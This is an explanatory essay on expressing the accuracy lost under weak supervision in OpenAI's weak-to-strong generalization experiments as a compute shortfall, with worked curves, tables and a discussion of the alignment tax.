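# Expressing weak-supervision losses as effective-compute equivalents

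## Weak supervision, lost accuracy and the alignment tax

In December 2023, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-4, after training on labels from a much weaker model at about the level of GPT-2, performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks. All three are OpenAI large language models, released between 2019 (GPT-2) and 2023 (GPT-4). A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "true" or "false" beside a statement, and the weaker model's labels were often wrong. GPT-4 ended up better at the tasks than the weaker model, but worse than it would have been with correct labels. The loss was roughly the difference in performance between GPT-4 and the model generation before it.

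Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this claim only for natural language processing (NLP) tasks, which in their case meant yes-or-no questions about short texts. The result also depends on an addition to ordinary training, the confidence loss, which rewards the model being trained for making firm predictions of its own even when they contradict the label. The team used a family of models of different sizes that share GPT-4's general architecture and training text, but according to a footnote, the family does not include the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. "GPT-2-level" therefore means a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability. OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), has "close to GPT-3.5-level performance" near the top and the more cautious "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" further down. This imprecision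 matters because the result is interesting for which smaller model GPT-4 came to resemble.

### Why a small model stands in for a person

Developers align today's AI assistants with what people want largely by relying on human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and choose which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the assistant to score well with the reward model. This method assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they usually can with a ten-line program. Burns and colleagues consider a system that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the system answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. People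 could still provide labels, but many would be wrong.

Researchers in 2023 could not directly study how people would supervise superhuman models. Collin Burns explained in a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that they did not have broadly superhuman models and would not have known how to measure whether such models were aligned. The team instead studied an analogous setup, with a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The experimenters have the correct answers but keep them from the large model, so they can check afterwards how much it learned from the small model's faulty labels. The method works with any pair of models and any task with known answers, and it is fast because no people need to label anything during the experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same analogy, describing the weak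 model as a stand-in for humans and the strong one as a stand-in for the much-smarter-than-human models they might have to oversee.

The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Training pushes the large model to reproduce the small model's labels, mistakes included, and a perfect copy would be no better than its teacher. But the large model may have already learned much of what the task requires from the vast amount of text it was trained on. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can generate complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to indicate which task to perform, and labels that are right most of the time might be enough for that. Burns told his audience that he held both expectations at once.

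A small model's mistakes may be nothing like those of a person supervising a more capable model, and Burns and colleagues list this as one weakness of their analogy.

### The three training runs

Each experiment trains three models on one task. All three start as pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training on a particular task that follows.

The team first made the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half, fine-tuned the small model on one half and used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels. These labels are probabilities, such as "72% likely to be true".

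The team then fine-tunes a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels rather than the correct ones. This is called naive fine-tuning when they add nothing else to help the student.

Finally, the team fine-tunes the same large pretrained model on correct labels instead. This model's score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues intend to capture "everything the strong model knows" about the task. The ceiling is the reference point for the whole measurement, but it would be unavailable in the situation the analogy describes, where nobody can supply correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and use the correct labels for measurement.

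Later researchers have taken over this design, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lays out the same steps. They have also taken over the number in which Burns and colleagues summarise the three scores, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{supervisor score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the same strong model trained with correct labels gets 80%, which is the ceiling. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling, 0 if it matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

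PGR is simple and lets researchers compare methods across tasks with different scores, which also makes it a convenient target. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents try to raise PGR by inventing better training methods.

### What the fraction leaves out

PGR is a fraction of a gap, and from the fraction alone a reader cannot work out how much model the weak labels cost.

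One problem with PGR is that the supervisor's score appears in the formula twice. Suppose again that the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, but the supervisor scores 70% instead of 60%. PGR falls from 0.75 (15/20) to 0.5 (5/10), even though the student is just as accurate and still five points below the ceiling. This doesn't matter when comparing methods with the same supervisor, but it matters a lot when measuring the accuracy lost by not having correct labels, because that loss is just the gap between the student and the ceiling. The formula breaks down when the supervisor outscores the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in those cases.

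The same five-point loss in accuracy can correspond to very different losses in effective compute, depending on how much accuracy improves with more training. Suppose that on one task, near the top of the range, a model with ten times the training compute scores five points higher. The student at 75% is then equivalent to a correctly supervised model with a tenth of the training compute. On another task, the same tenfold increase might add only two and a half points, so the five-point loss would correspond to a model with a hundredth of the training compute. With a supervisor at 60%, PGR is 0.75 in both cases.

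A sensible way to measure the loss from weak supervision is to find the smaller model that, with correct labels, would have done as well as the weakly supervised student, and then take the difference in training between the two. The comparison with GPT-3.5 does this informally. Putting a number on the difference requires a unit, and the usual one is compute.

### Compute as the unit

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to pretrain a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. Because the quantities vary so widely, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The models that Burns and colleagues used span seven OOMs of pretraining compute, so the largest took about ten million times as much as the smallest.

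However, raw compute is a poor way to compare models from different generations, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. A model from 2023 gets more out of each operation than a model from 2019 did. In a post on algorithmic efficiency, OpenAI compared adjusting compute for the year it is used to adjusting dollars for inflation, except that a unit of compute achieves more over time, while a dollar buys less.

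*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the efficiency gain is 3, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute on the old scale. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the terms "physical" and "effective" FLOP for the same distinction. The definition assumes that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, which Epoch AI calls oversimplified. Some improvements seem to help large runs more than small ones.

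Adjusting raw compute to effective compute probably matters little within OpenAI's weak-supervision experiment. The models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, so a model with ten times the raw compute also has about ten times the effective compute. (In his talk, Burns labels the horizontal axis of his plots "effective compute".) The adjustment is necessary for matching a point on the scale to a well-known model such as GPT-3.5, which was trained differently from the smaller models in the GPT-4 family and can be compared with them only on an adjusted scale.

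### The alignment tax

Compute is also one of the units people use to measure the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is everything extra it takes to make sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, includes money, developer time, extra compute and lost performance in the tax. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no system. Most people who use the term expect the tax to fall somewhere in between, which is why its size is worth estimating.

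The alignment tax is worth estimating mainly because developers compete. A developer without rivals could accept a large tax and merely finish later, but one with rivals has to consider that some of them may not accept it. If a safe training method required one OOM more compute, a company would have to spend $100 million on a training run to match the performance a less careful rival gets for about $10 million, and it would be under great pressure to drop the method. It could probably absorb a tax of 5%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that developers who put less into alignment may scale up their systems faster. The others then either cut back on safety to keep up, or hold firm and leave the most powerful systems in the hands of the least cautious developers.

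This can happen even if no one is reckless. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a collective action problem, in which most developers would prefer the low-risk path but a few defections can start a race to the bottom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for countries that think others are not taking comparable safety measures.

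The Alignment Forum entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with identifying two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can become more willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. Work on training methods mostly aims to reduce it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes one such method, assumes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is easy to implement and does little damage to a model's general capabilities.

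The alignment tax may grow as systems improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents an economic model in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. In this model, if the effort needed to make a system safe rises steeply enough with its performance, cheaper compute makes the world less safe, because developers put the savings into performance.

Burns and colleagues never use the term "alignment tax", so reading their result as a measurement of one is an inference, though a natural one. If people can give only weak supervision to a very capable system, and the system then performs like a smaller one, its developer has paid for a large model and got the performance of a small one. This loss is a tax in the sense above only if a less careful developer could get the full performance some other way, for instance by training on profits or some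 other easily measured outcome without asking whether the system does what people intend. If that developer has only the same weak labels and loses just as much performance, the loss gives neither developer a reason to skip alignment.

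## How a score is converted into a smaller model

Experimenters can compute PGR from only three scores, but they need several more to find which smaller model a weakly supervised student matches. To get them, they fine-tune models of different sizes on correct labels and test each one. Plotting these scores against pretraining compute gives the ground-truth curve, A(C), where A is the score that a model with pretraining compute C reaches when its labels are correct.

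Two of the three models in a weak-supervision experiment lie on this curve. The strong ceiling is at the right-hand end, and the weak supervisor, a small model that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned on correct labels, is further left. The student is directly below the ceiling because it has the same compute but a lower score.

### Reading the curve backwards

People normally use a curve like this to go from compute to score. The conversion goes from score to compute. Start at the student's score S, move left at the same height until you meet the curve, and read off the compute there. This is the equivalent compute, C_eq:

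$$A(C_{eq}) = S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_{eq} = A^{-1}(S)$$

The compute shortfall is the student's actual compute divided by its equivalent compute:

$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{C_{strong}}{C_{eq}}, \qquad \text{or in OOMs} \qquad \log_{10} C_{strong} - \log_{10} C_{eq}$$

If a student pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs only as well as a model pretrained with 10²³ FLOP and given correct labels, the shortfall is 10x, or one OOM. A student that matches its ceiling has a shortfall of 1x, or zero OOMs.

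### A shortcut for straight curves

Someone who knows the PGR and the sizes of the two models, but not the whole curve, can still estimate the shortfall by assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

Call the supervisor's score W, the number of points per OOM m, and the distance between supervisor and student G, in OOMs. The ceiling is then W + mG. The student has recovered a fraction PGR of the gap, so its score is W + PGR × mG. A correctly supervised model that is x OOMs above the supervisor scores W + mx. This equals the student's score when x = PGR × G. The slope m has dropped out, and what remains is

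$$\text{shortfall in OOMs} = (1 - \text{PGR}) \times G$$

With a gap of 4 OOMs and a PGR of 0.8, the shortfall is 0.8 OOM, or about 6x. The same PGR with a gap of 7 OOMs gives a shortfall of 1.4 OOMs, or about 25x.

Some measures of performance rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports this for the Elo ratings (the kind chess players have) of game-playing agents. Accuracy can't do this for long, because it can't go above 100% and, on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, it rarely goes far below 50%. An accuracy curve that covers enough compute will usually be flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

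### When the curve bends

On an invented task, correctly supervised models score 60, 75, 84, 89 and 92% at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 OOMs above the supervisor. The supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 92%, so the gap is 32 points. A student with a PGR of 0.8 recovers 25.6 of those points and scores 85.6%.

That score, 85.6%, falls between the models at 2 and 3 OOMs. A straight line puts it at 2 + 1.6/5 = 2.32 OOMs. The student is at 4 OOMs, so its shortfall is 1.68 OOMs, or about 48x, compared with 6x from the shortcut. A smooth curve through the same points would reach 85.6% slightly earlier and put the shortfall a little above 50x, so the interpolation method matters much less than the bend.

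| PGR | Student's score | Equivalent compute (OOMs above supervisor) | Shortfall from the curve | Shortfall from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68.0% | 0.53 | 3.47 OOMs (2,900x) | 3 OOMs (1,000x) |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 1.11 | 2.89 OOMs (770x) | 2 OOMs (100x) |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 2.32 | 1.68 OOMs (48x) | 0.8 OOM (6.3x) |
| 0.9 | 88.8% | 2.96 | 1.04 OOMs (11x) | 0.4 OOM (2.5x) |
| 0.95 | 90.4% | 3.47 | 0.53 OOM (3.4x) | 0.2 OOM (1.6x) |

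The shortcut's estimate is too low in every row, by nearly a factor of eight in the middle of the table. Most of this curve's gains come early, so a student can recover most of the points and still only match a fairly small model.

A curve that bends the other way reverses the error. If the scores were 60, 63, 68, 77 and 92%, with the large gains at the end, a PGR of 0.8 would still correspond to a score of 85.6%, but the equivalent compute would be 3.57 OOMs and the shortfall only 2.7x. So the same PGR over the same gap can correspond to a shortfall of 2.7x, 6x or 48x, depending on the shape of the curve.

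Because the curve bends, the compute equivalent of one point of accuracy also depends on where the point falls. At the top of the original curve, the last OOM adds three points, so one point is worth a third of an OOM, or about 2.2x compute. At the bottom, the first OOM adds 15 points, so one point is worth about 1.2x. Reducing a student's loss by one point therefore saves far more compute near the ceiling than near the supervisor's level, even though PGR rises by the same amount in both places.

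### Equivalent compute and catch-up compute

The shortfall concerns compute the developer has already used. A developer might also want to know the catch-up compute, which is how much more compute a weakly supervised model would need to reach the score that the original model would have reached with correct labels. In addition to the ground-truth curve, this requires a second curve for students of increasing size that all learn from the same weak supervisor. You can find the catch-up compute by starting at the ceiling and moving right to this second curve.

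The shortfall and the catch-up compute are equal when both curves are straight and parallel. If the curves are straight but have different slopes, a student d points below its ceiling has a shortfall of d/m OOMs and needs d/m′ OOMs to catch up, where m is the slope of the ground-truth curve and m′ is the slope of the weakly supervised curve. If weak labels halve the benefit of each OOM, catching up takes twice as many OOMs as the shortfall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same geometry for improved algorithms. An algorithm that raises the whole line saves the same factor of compute everywhere, but one that makes the line steeper saves different factors at different levels.

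Catch-up compute can be much larger than the shortfall. The student in the invented example is 6.4 points below its ceiling, with a shortfall of 48x. If its own curve rises by two points per OOM from there, it needs 3.2 OOMs to catch up, or about 1,600x more compute. At one point per OOM, it needs 6.4 OOMs, or about 2.5 million times more. If the curve is flat, the catch-up compute is infinite. This may happen in practice, since the accuracy of Burns and colleagues' naively trained chess students flattened out as the gap between supervisor and student grew.

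Catch-up compute is also harder to measure. A student that scores between its supervisor and its ceiling matches a model between them in size, which experimenters can train. But catching up takes a model larger than any in the experiment, so they have to extrapolate the weakly supervised curve.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers had used the same conversion before the OpenAI experiment, mostly to measure improvements. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used an early version in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* to study how game-playing agents improve with scale, after finding that game scores were a poor unit. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. They replaced the score with equivalent compute, which they call intrinsic performance and define as the minimum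 compute with which any model in a given family reaches the same score, averaged over several training runs.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* points out that intrinsic performance cannot show how performance grows with compute, because for the most efficient models it equals compute by definition. A compute shortfall has the same limitation. On the invented curve, a tenfold shortfall is a loss of three points for a student at 4 OOMs and of 15 points for a student at 1 OOM. Judging whether the loss matters in practice therefore requires the points as well.

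The standard version is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it a web browser or having it write out its reasoning. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
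2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

When there are at least three model sizes and their scores fit a simple curve f of performance against compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is calculated as f⁻¹(P)/C, where P is the improved model's performance and C is its training compute. If weak labels replace the technique and a ground-truth curve replaces f, the formula becomes C_eq/C_strong. This is the reciprocal of the compute shortfall, so a 48x shortfall is a CEG of 1/48.

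Davidson and colleagues also mention an equally valid definition, the compute that a technique saves at constant performance, and warn that the two definitions give different values when a technique's benefit varies with scale. Equivalent and catch-up compute differ in the same way. If we treat correct labels as the technique and weak labels as the starting point, the catch-up compute is the extra compute that weak labels require, and the shortfall is the compute that correct labels save.

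Most of the techniques they survey have a CEG above 5, and some are above 20. They ran no experiments and often had too few model sizes to fit a curve, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For instance, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that checks its solutions to maths problems beats one with 175 billion that doesn't. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is more than 26.

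Bounds like this are also useful for weak supervision. The student with 85.6% scores higher than the correctly supervised model at 2 OOMs and lower than the one at 3 OOMs, so its shortfall is between 10x and 100x, assuming only that scores rise with compute. OpenAI's "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" is a bound of this kind.

Fitted curves can be very inaccurate outside the range of the data. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of PaLM, a Google language model, and used it to value Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text. With majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, the line gave a CEG of 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 12 on an easier science one. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high. They also warn that a high CEG may only mean that extra compute barely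 improves performance on the task. A large compute shortfall could have the same explanation.

### One factor or many

A CEG is a single number, but the gain it measures may change with scale. To account for this, the main recent refinement, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), uses a function f(C), defined so that a new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. If the old algorithm is training on weak labels and the new one is training on correct labels, f(C) is exactly the compute shortfall of a student with compute C. A reported shortfall is therefore the value of f at one level of compute, and should be given with the size of the student.

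Their experiments show how much the choice of comparison point can matter. They compared the compute that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older design, needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes algorithms whose large benefits appear only with more compute from those that help at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, in the second group.

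Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains do not simply multiply. The individual improvements between the LSTM and the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7x, but together they yielded 7.9x. Multiplying a shortfall from weak labels by the compute overhead of another safety measure could therefore give the wrong total.

I think the concept most similar to the compute shortfall concerns a deliberate loss of ability rather than improvements.

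Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small language models, as a stand-in for knowledge that developers might consider dangerous. They then calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data needs to reach the same loss on medical articles. For their largest model, removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) gave a slowdown of more than 7,000x, and removing whole documents gave about 30x. They describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude of compute, but 7,000x is nearly four, so they presumably got the larger figure by extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest model.

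Using loss rather than accuracy was probably wise. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, as would any sufficiently small model, so accuracy could not have identified a single equivalent size.

### Choices that change the answer

An equivalent model always belongs to a particular model family, so the conversion depends on which family is used. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10x more pretraining compute to match o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on three benchmarks. The factor would be smaller for a family that gained more from each tenfold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain from written-out reasoning at about 9 on a maths benchmark with PaLM, but mostly between 1.2 and 2 with another family on other tasks. They attribute the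 difference partly to the tasks and partly to PaLM's largest model, which had too little training data for its size. Such a model makes the family's scaling curve too flat, which exaggerates a compute shortfall.

If a method for improving students would also improve models trained on correct labels, experimenters should apply it to every model on the ground-truth curve. Burns and colleagues did this for the ceiling when they gave their reward models extra training on the text of the task. The compute used for fine-tuning hardly matters, since Davidson and colleagues find that it is typically below 1% of the original training compute.

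Within one model family, the choice between raw and effective compute doesn't affect the result, because the adjustment multiplies C_strong and C_eq by the same factor. The choice matters between generations, where a single factor may not be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the work of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large models. That seems too strong, because their scaling experiments stop at 29 million parameters and the rest is extrapolation.

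The result can change by a large factor depending on whether tasks are averaged before or after conversion. Suppose a student loses four points on each of two tasks, and one OOM of compute adds ten points on the first task and two on the second. The shortfalls are then 0.4 and 2 OOMs, which average to 1.2 OOMs, or about 16x. Averaging the curves before converting gives six points per OOM and a shortfall of 0.67 OOM, or about 4.6x. Burns and colleagues plot the median accuracy over 22 language tasks, so a conversion from that plot may differ from the median of 22 separate conversions.

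Noise in the score affects the conversion most where the curve is flat. With 1,000 test questions, a score of 85.6% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On the invented curve, raising the student's score by that much reduces its shortfall from 48x to 29x, and lowering it by the same amount increases the shortfall to 79x. These figures don't account for noise in the curve itself.

Larger models do worse on some tasks. Burns and colleagues saw this on some datasets even with correct labels, and a score can then match more than one model size. Suppose the ground-truth scores are 60, 75, 85 and 83% at 0 to 3 OOMs, and a student at 3 OOMs scores 84%. The student's score is above its 83% ceiling, but the curve passes through 84% at both 1.9 and 2.5 OOMs, so the shortfall could be either 13x or 3x. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem with Aqua, a set of algebra questions, on which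 a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. Their fitted line sloped downwards, so an improved score corresponded to a smaller model and the CEG was 0.05, a figure they call meaningless. Experimenters can leave such tasks out, but they then need to state that the shortfall covers only tasks on which scale helps.

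## The 2023 OpenAI experiment read as compute

Burns and colleagues trained supervisors, students and correctly supervised models at many sizes, which provides nearly everything the conversion requires. However, they published the resulting curves as plots, without a table of scores. Any estimate of the compute shortfall therefore has to rely on the percentages in their text and their models' positions on the compute axis.

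In a set of chess plots in the appendix of the paper's conference version, Burns and colleagues label nine models with the share of GPT-4's pretraining compute that each one used. The model closest to GPT-4 used about 1/40, followed by models at about 1/250, 1/1,260, 1/16,000, 1/160,000 and 1/10,000,000, and two smaller ones. No model lies between 1/40 and GPT-4 itself, which is unfortunate because the best students probably belong in or near that range. Elsewhere in the paper, the scale for the compute gap between supervisor and student ends at a factor of 10⁷, so the smallest supervisor in the main experiments was probably the model at 1/10,000,000.

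### Three kinds of task

The language tasks come from 22 public datasets, whose subjects include ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one statement follows from another. The team turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones by pairing each question with one candidate answer at a time and asking whether it was correct. They also balanced the classes, so guessing scores 50%.

In the chess task, a model reads the moves of a game so far and has to produce the best next move. The weak labels are single moves rather than probabilities, and there are many more than two possible answers. The team used 50,000 puzzles to train each supervisor, another 50,000 to train the students and 5,000 to test them.

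The reward-modelling task, predicting which of two replies a person preferred, is the closest of the three to how developers align assistants today. The data came from OpenAI's training of ChatGPT's reward models. The team measured only the accuracy of these predictions and did not use the reward models to train an assistant.

With naive fine-tuning, students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, they recovered between almost none of the gap and a little over 40%. On reward modelling, they usually recovered around 10%.

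The team checked its methods against the correct answers many times while developing them, which could have made the results look better than they are. To limit this, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss is meant to stop the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. With naive fine-tuning, the team saw signs of such copying even on limited data. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes well before it finished its first pass through the training data.

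The confidence loss replaces the usual training penalty with a mixture of two:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The target in the second term is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 (yes) if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 (no) otherwise. The weight α controls how much the student's own answer counts.

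This is the same as training the student on one blended target, (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times the student's rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance of yes and the student gives 80%. Naive fine-tuning, where α is 0, pulls the student down towards 30%. The team set α to 0.75 for the largest students, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student's answer up slightly. Even if the supervisor were certain of no, the target would still be 0.75. For smaller students α was 0.5, which makes the target 0.65, so the student moves part of the way towards the supervisor.

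A student that learns from its own answers could become confident about the wrong thing, such as answering yes to everything. To reduce this risk, the team starts the weight α at 0 and raises it during the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the weak labels what the task is. They also adjust the threshold t for each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers count as yes. This adjustment makes sense only because the team had balanced the classes, and they note that it is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. It made little difference for most pairs of models but a significant one in a few cases.

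With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If accuracy rose linearly over the 7 OOMs between the two models, the shortfall would fall from 5.25 OOMs to 1.4. GPT-4 would go from matching a correctly supervised model with 1/180,000 of its compute to matching one with 1/25. The extra loss term, which takes almost no compute to calculate, would therefore increase equivalent compute about 7,000x.

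The confidence loss seems to help by making students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Naively trained students agree with their supervisors more often than the supervisors are right, so they must be reproducing some of the errors. Students trained with the confidence loss agree with their supervisors less, mainly on the questions the supervisors got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, a student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor's labels.

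Results from early stopping support the same conclusion. The team could identify the best moment to stop training only by using the correct answers. For large gaps, stopping then raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with naive fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the loss had already removed much of the harm from training too long.

Many other ways to discourage copying brought no clear improvement, including stronger limits on how far training could change the student, averaging the student's weights during training, and adding random noise to the labels. Keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The team did not tune these methods carefully, so some might work better than they appeared to.

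The confidence loss does slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, and it can hurt performance on datasets where larger models get worse even with correct labels. On many other datasets, students recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors, so the compute shortfall on those tasks must be close to 1x. The median recovery of nearly 80% falls between these tasks and those where the method did little.

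### A quarter or a half

Burns and colleagues give two figures for naive fine-tuning that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. In their results, they report about 25% for the smallest supervisor.

Both could be right if the GPT-2-level model is larger than the smallest supervisor, since PGR on language tasks rises with the size of the supervisor. The paper gives no compute figure for the GPT-2-level model, but it can be roughly estimated. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, related the plots to model sizes by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On these assumptions, a model the size of the real GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, would have used about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of GPT-4's compute.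 That is between the family members at one ten-millionth and 1/160,000, either of which could reasonably be called GPT-2-level.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the introduction also reports nearly 80% for the GPT-2-level supervisor with the confidence loss, and the results section gives the same figure for the smallest supervisor. Perhaps "GPT-2-level" loosely covers several small supervisors, with naive results ranging from 25% to 50% or more and results near 80% for all of them with the confidence loss. An appendix gives average PGRs of around 0.2 without the loss and 0.8 with it, which supports the lower naive figure for at least one supervisor.

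The choice has a large effect on the compute estimate. These are the shortfalls if the curve is straight:

| Supervisor's share of GPT-4's compute | Method | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000,000 | Naive | 25% | 5.25 OOMs (180,000x) |
| 1/10,000,000 | Naive | 50% | 3.5 OOMs (3,200x) |
| 1/160,000 | Naive | 50% | 2.6 OOMs (400x) |
| 1/10,000,000 | Confidence loss | 80% | 1.4 OOMs (25x) |
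| 1/160,000 | Confidence loss | 80% | 1.04 OOMs (11x) |

The naive estimates differ by a factor of 450, while the two estimates with the confidence loss differ by little more than a factor of two. The headline result therefore depends much less on the meaning of "GPT-2-level" than the naive result does.

### Locating the student on the curve

A straight line is only a first guess at the curve's shape. The plot with the confidence loss shows median accuracy over the 22 tasks on an axis from 50% to 100%, and without the plotted values it is hard to tell by eye whether a student matches one model or the next. But the PGR and the positions of the models are enough to work out what shape the curve would need for the student to match either one.

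With a PGR of 80%, the student performs as well as a correctly supervised model that has 20% of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling left to close. The table shows how much of the gap between the smallest supervisor and the ceiling each model in the family would have left to close if the curve were straight.

| Correctly supervised model's share of GPT-4's compute | OOMs below GPT-4 | Share of the climb still to come |
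|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 1/250 | 2.4 | 34% |
| 1/1,260 | 3.1 | 44% |
| 1/16,000 | 4.2 | 60% |

If the curve is straight, the student lands just above the model with 1/40 of the compute, a shortfall of 25x. A slight flattening at the top would change this. If the last 1.6 OOMs add less than a fifth of the total accuracy gain, instead of 23%, the student falls below that model and its shortfall exceeds 40x. A shortfall above 250x would require the last 2.4 OOMs to add less than a fifth, compared with 34% on a straight line. That bend would be pronounced, but possible for accuracy approaching 100%. A shortfall above 1,260x would require the last 3.1 OOMs to add less than half of what they would on a straight line.

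Some flattening is likely, because accuracy has a maximum and because the datasets on which larger models do worse lower the top of the median curve. A shortfall of 25x to 250x seems the most reasonable reading. The upper part of this range is less certain because it depends on a flat part of the curve.

### What "GPT-3.5-level" means

The comparison with GPT-3.5 gives another estimate of the shortfall. The real GPT-3.5 is not in the family, so the name only marks a scale. Burns and colleagues do not define the levels, but they describe the student in one of their reward-modelling comparisons as a "3.5-level model", and the plots for the same method end near a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. The closest models in the family are at 1/40 and 1/250. If one of them is the 3.5-level model, a student close to GPT-3.5 level has a shortfall of roughly 40x or 250x, which agrees well with the reading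 from the curve.

Estimates of the real models' training compute give a lower figure. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large AI systems, lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI counts the original GPT-4 among the models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-3, *GPT-4 Predictions* uses 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, from Epoch AI's dataset. GPT-4 therefore used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 1.8 OOMs more.

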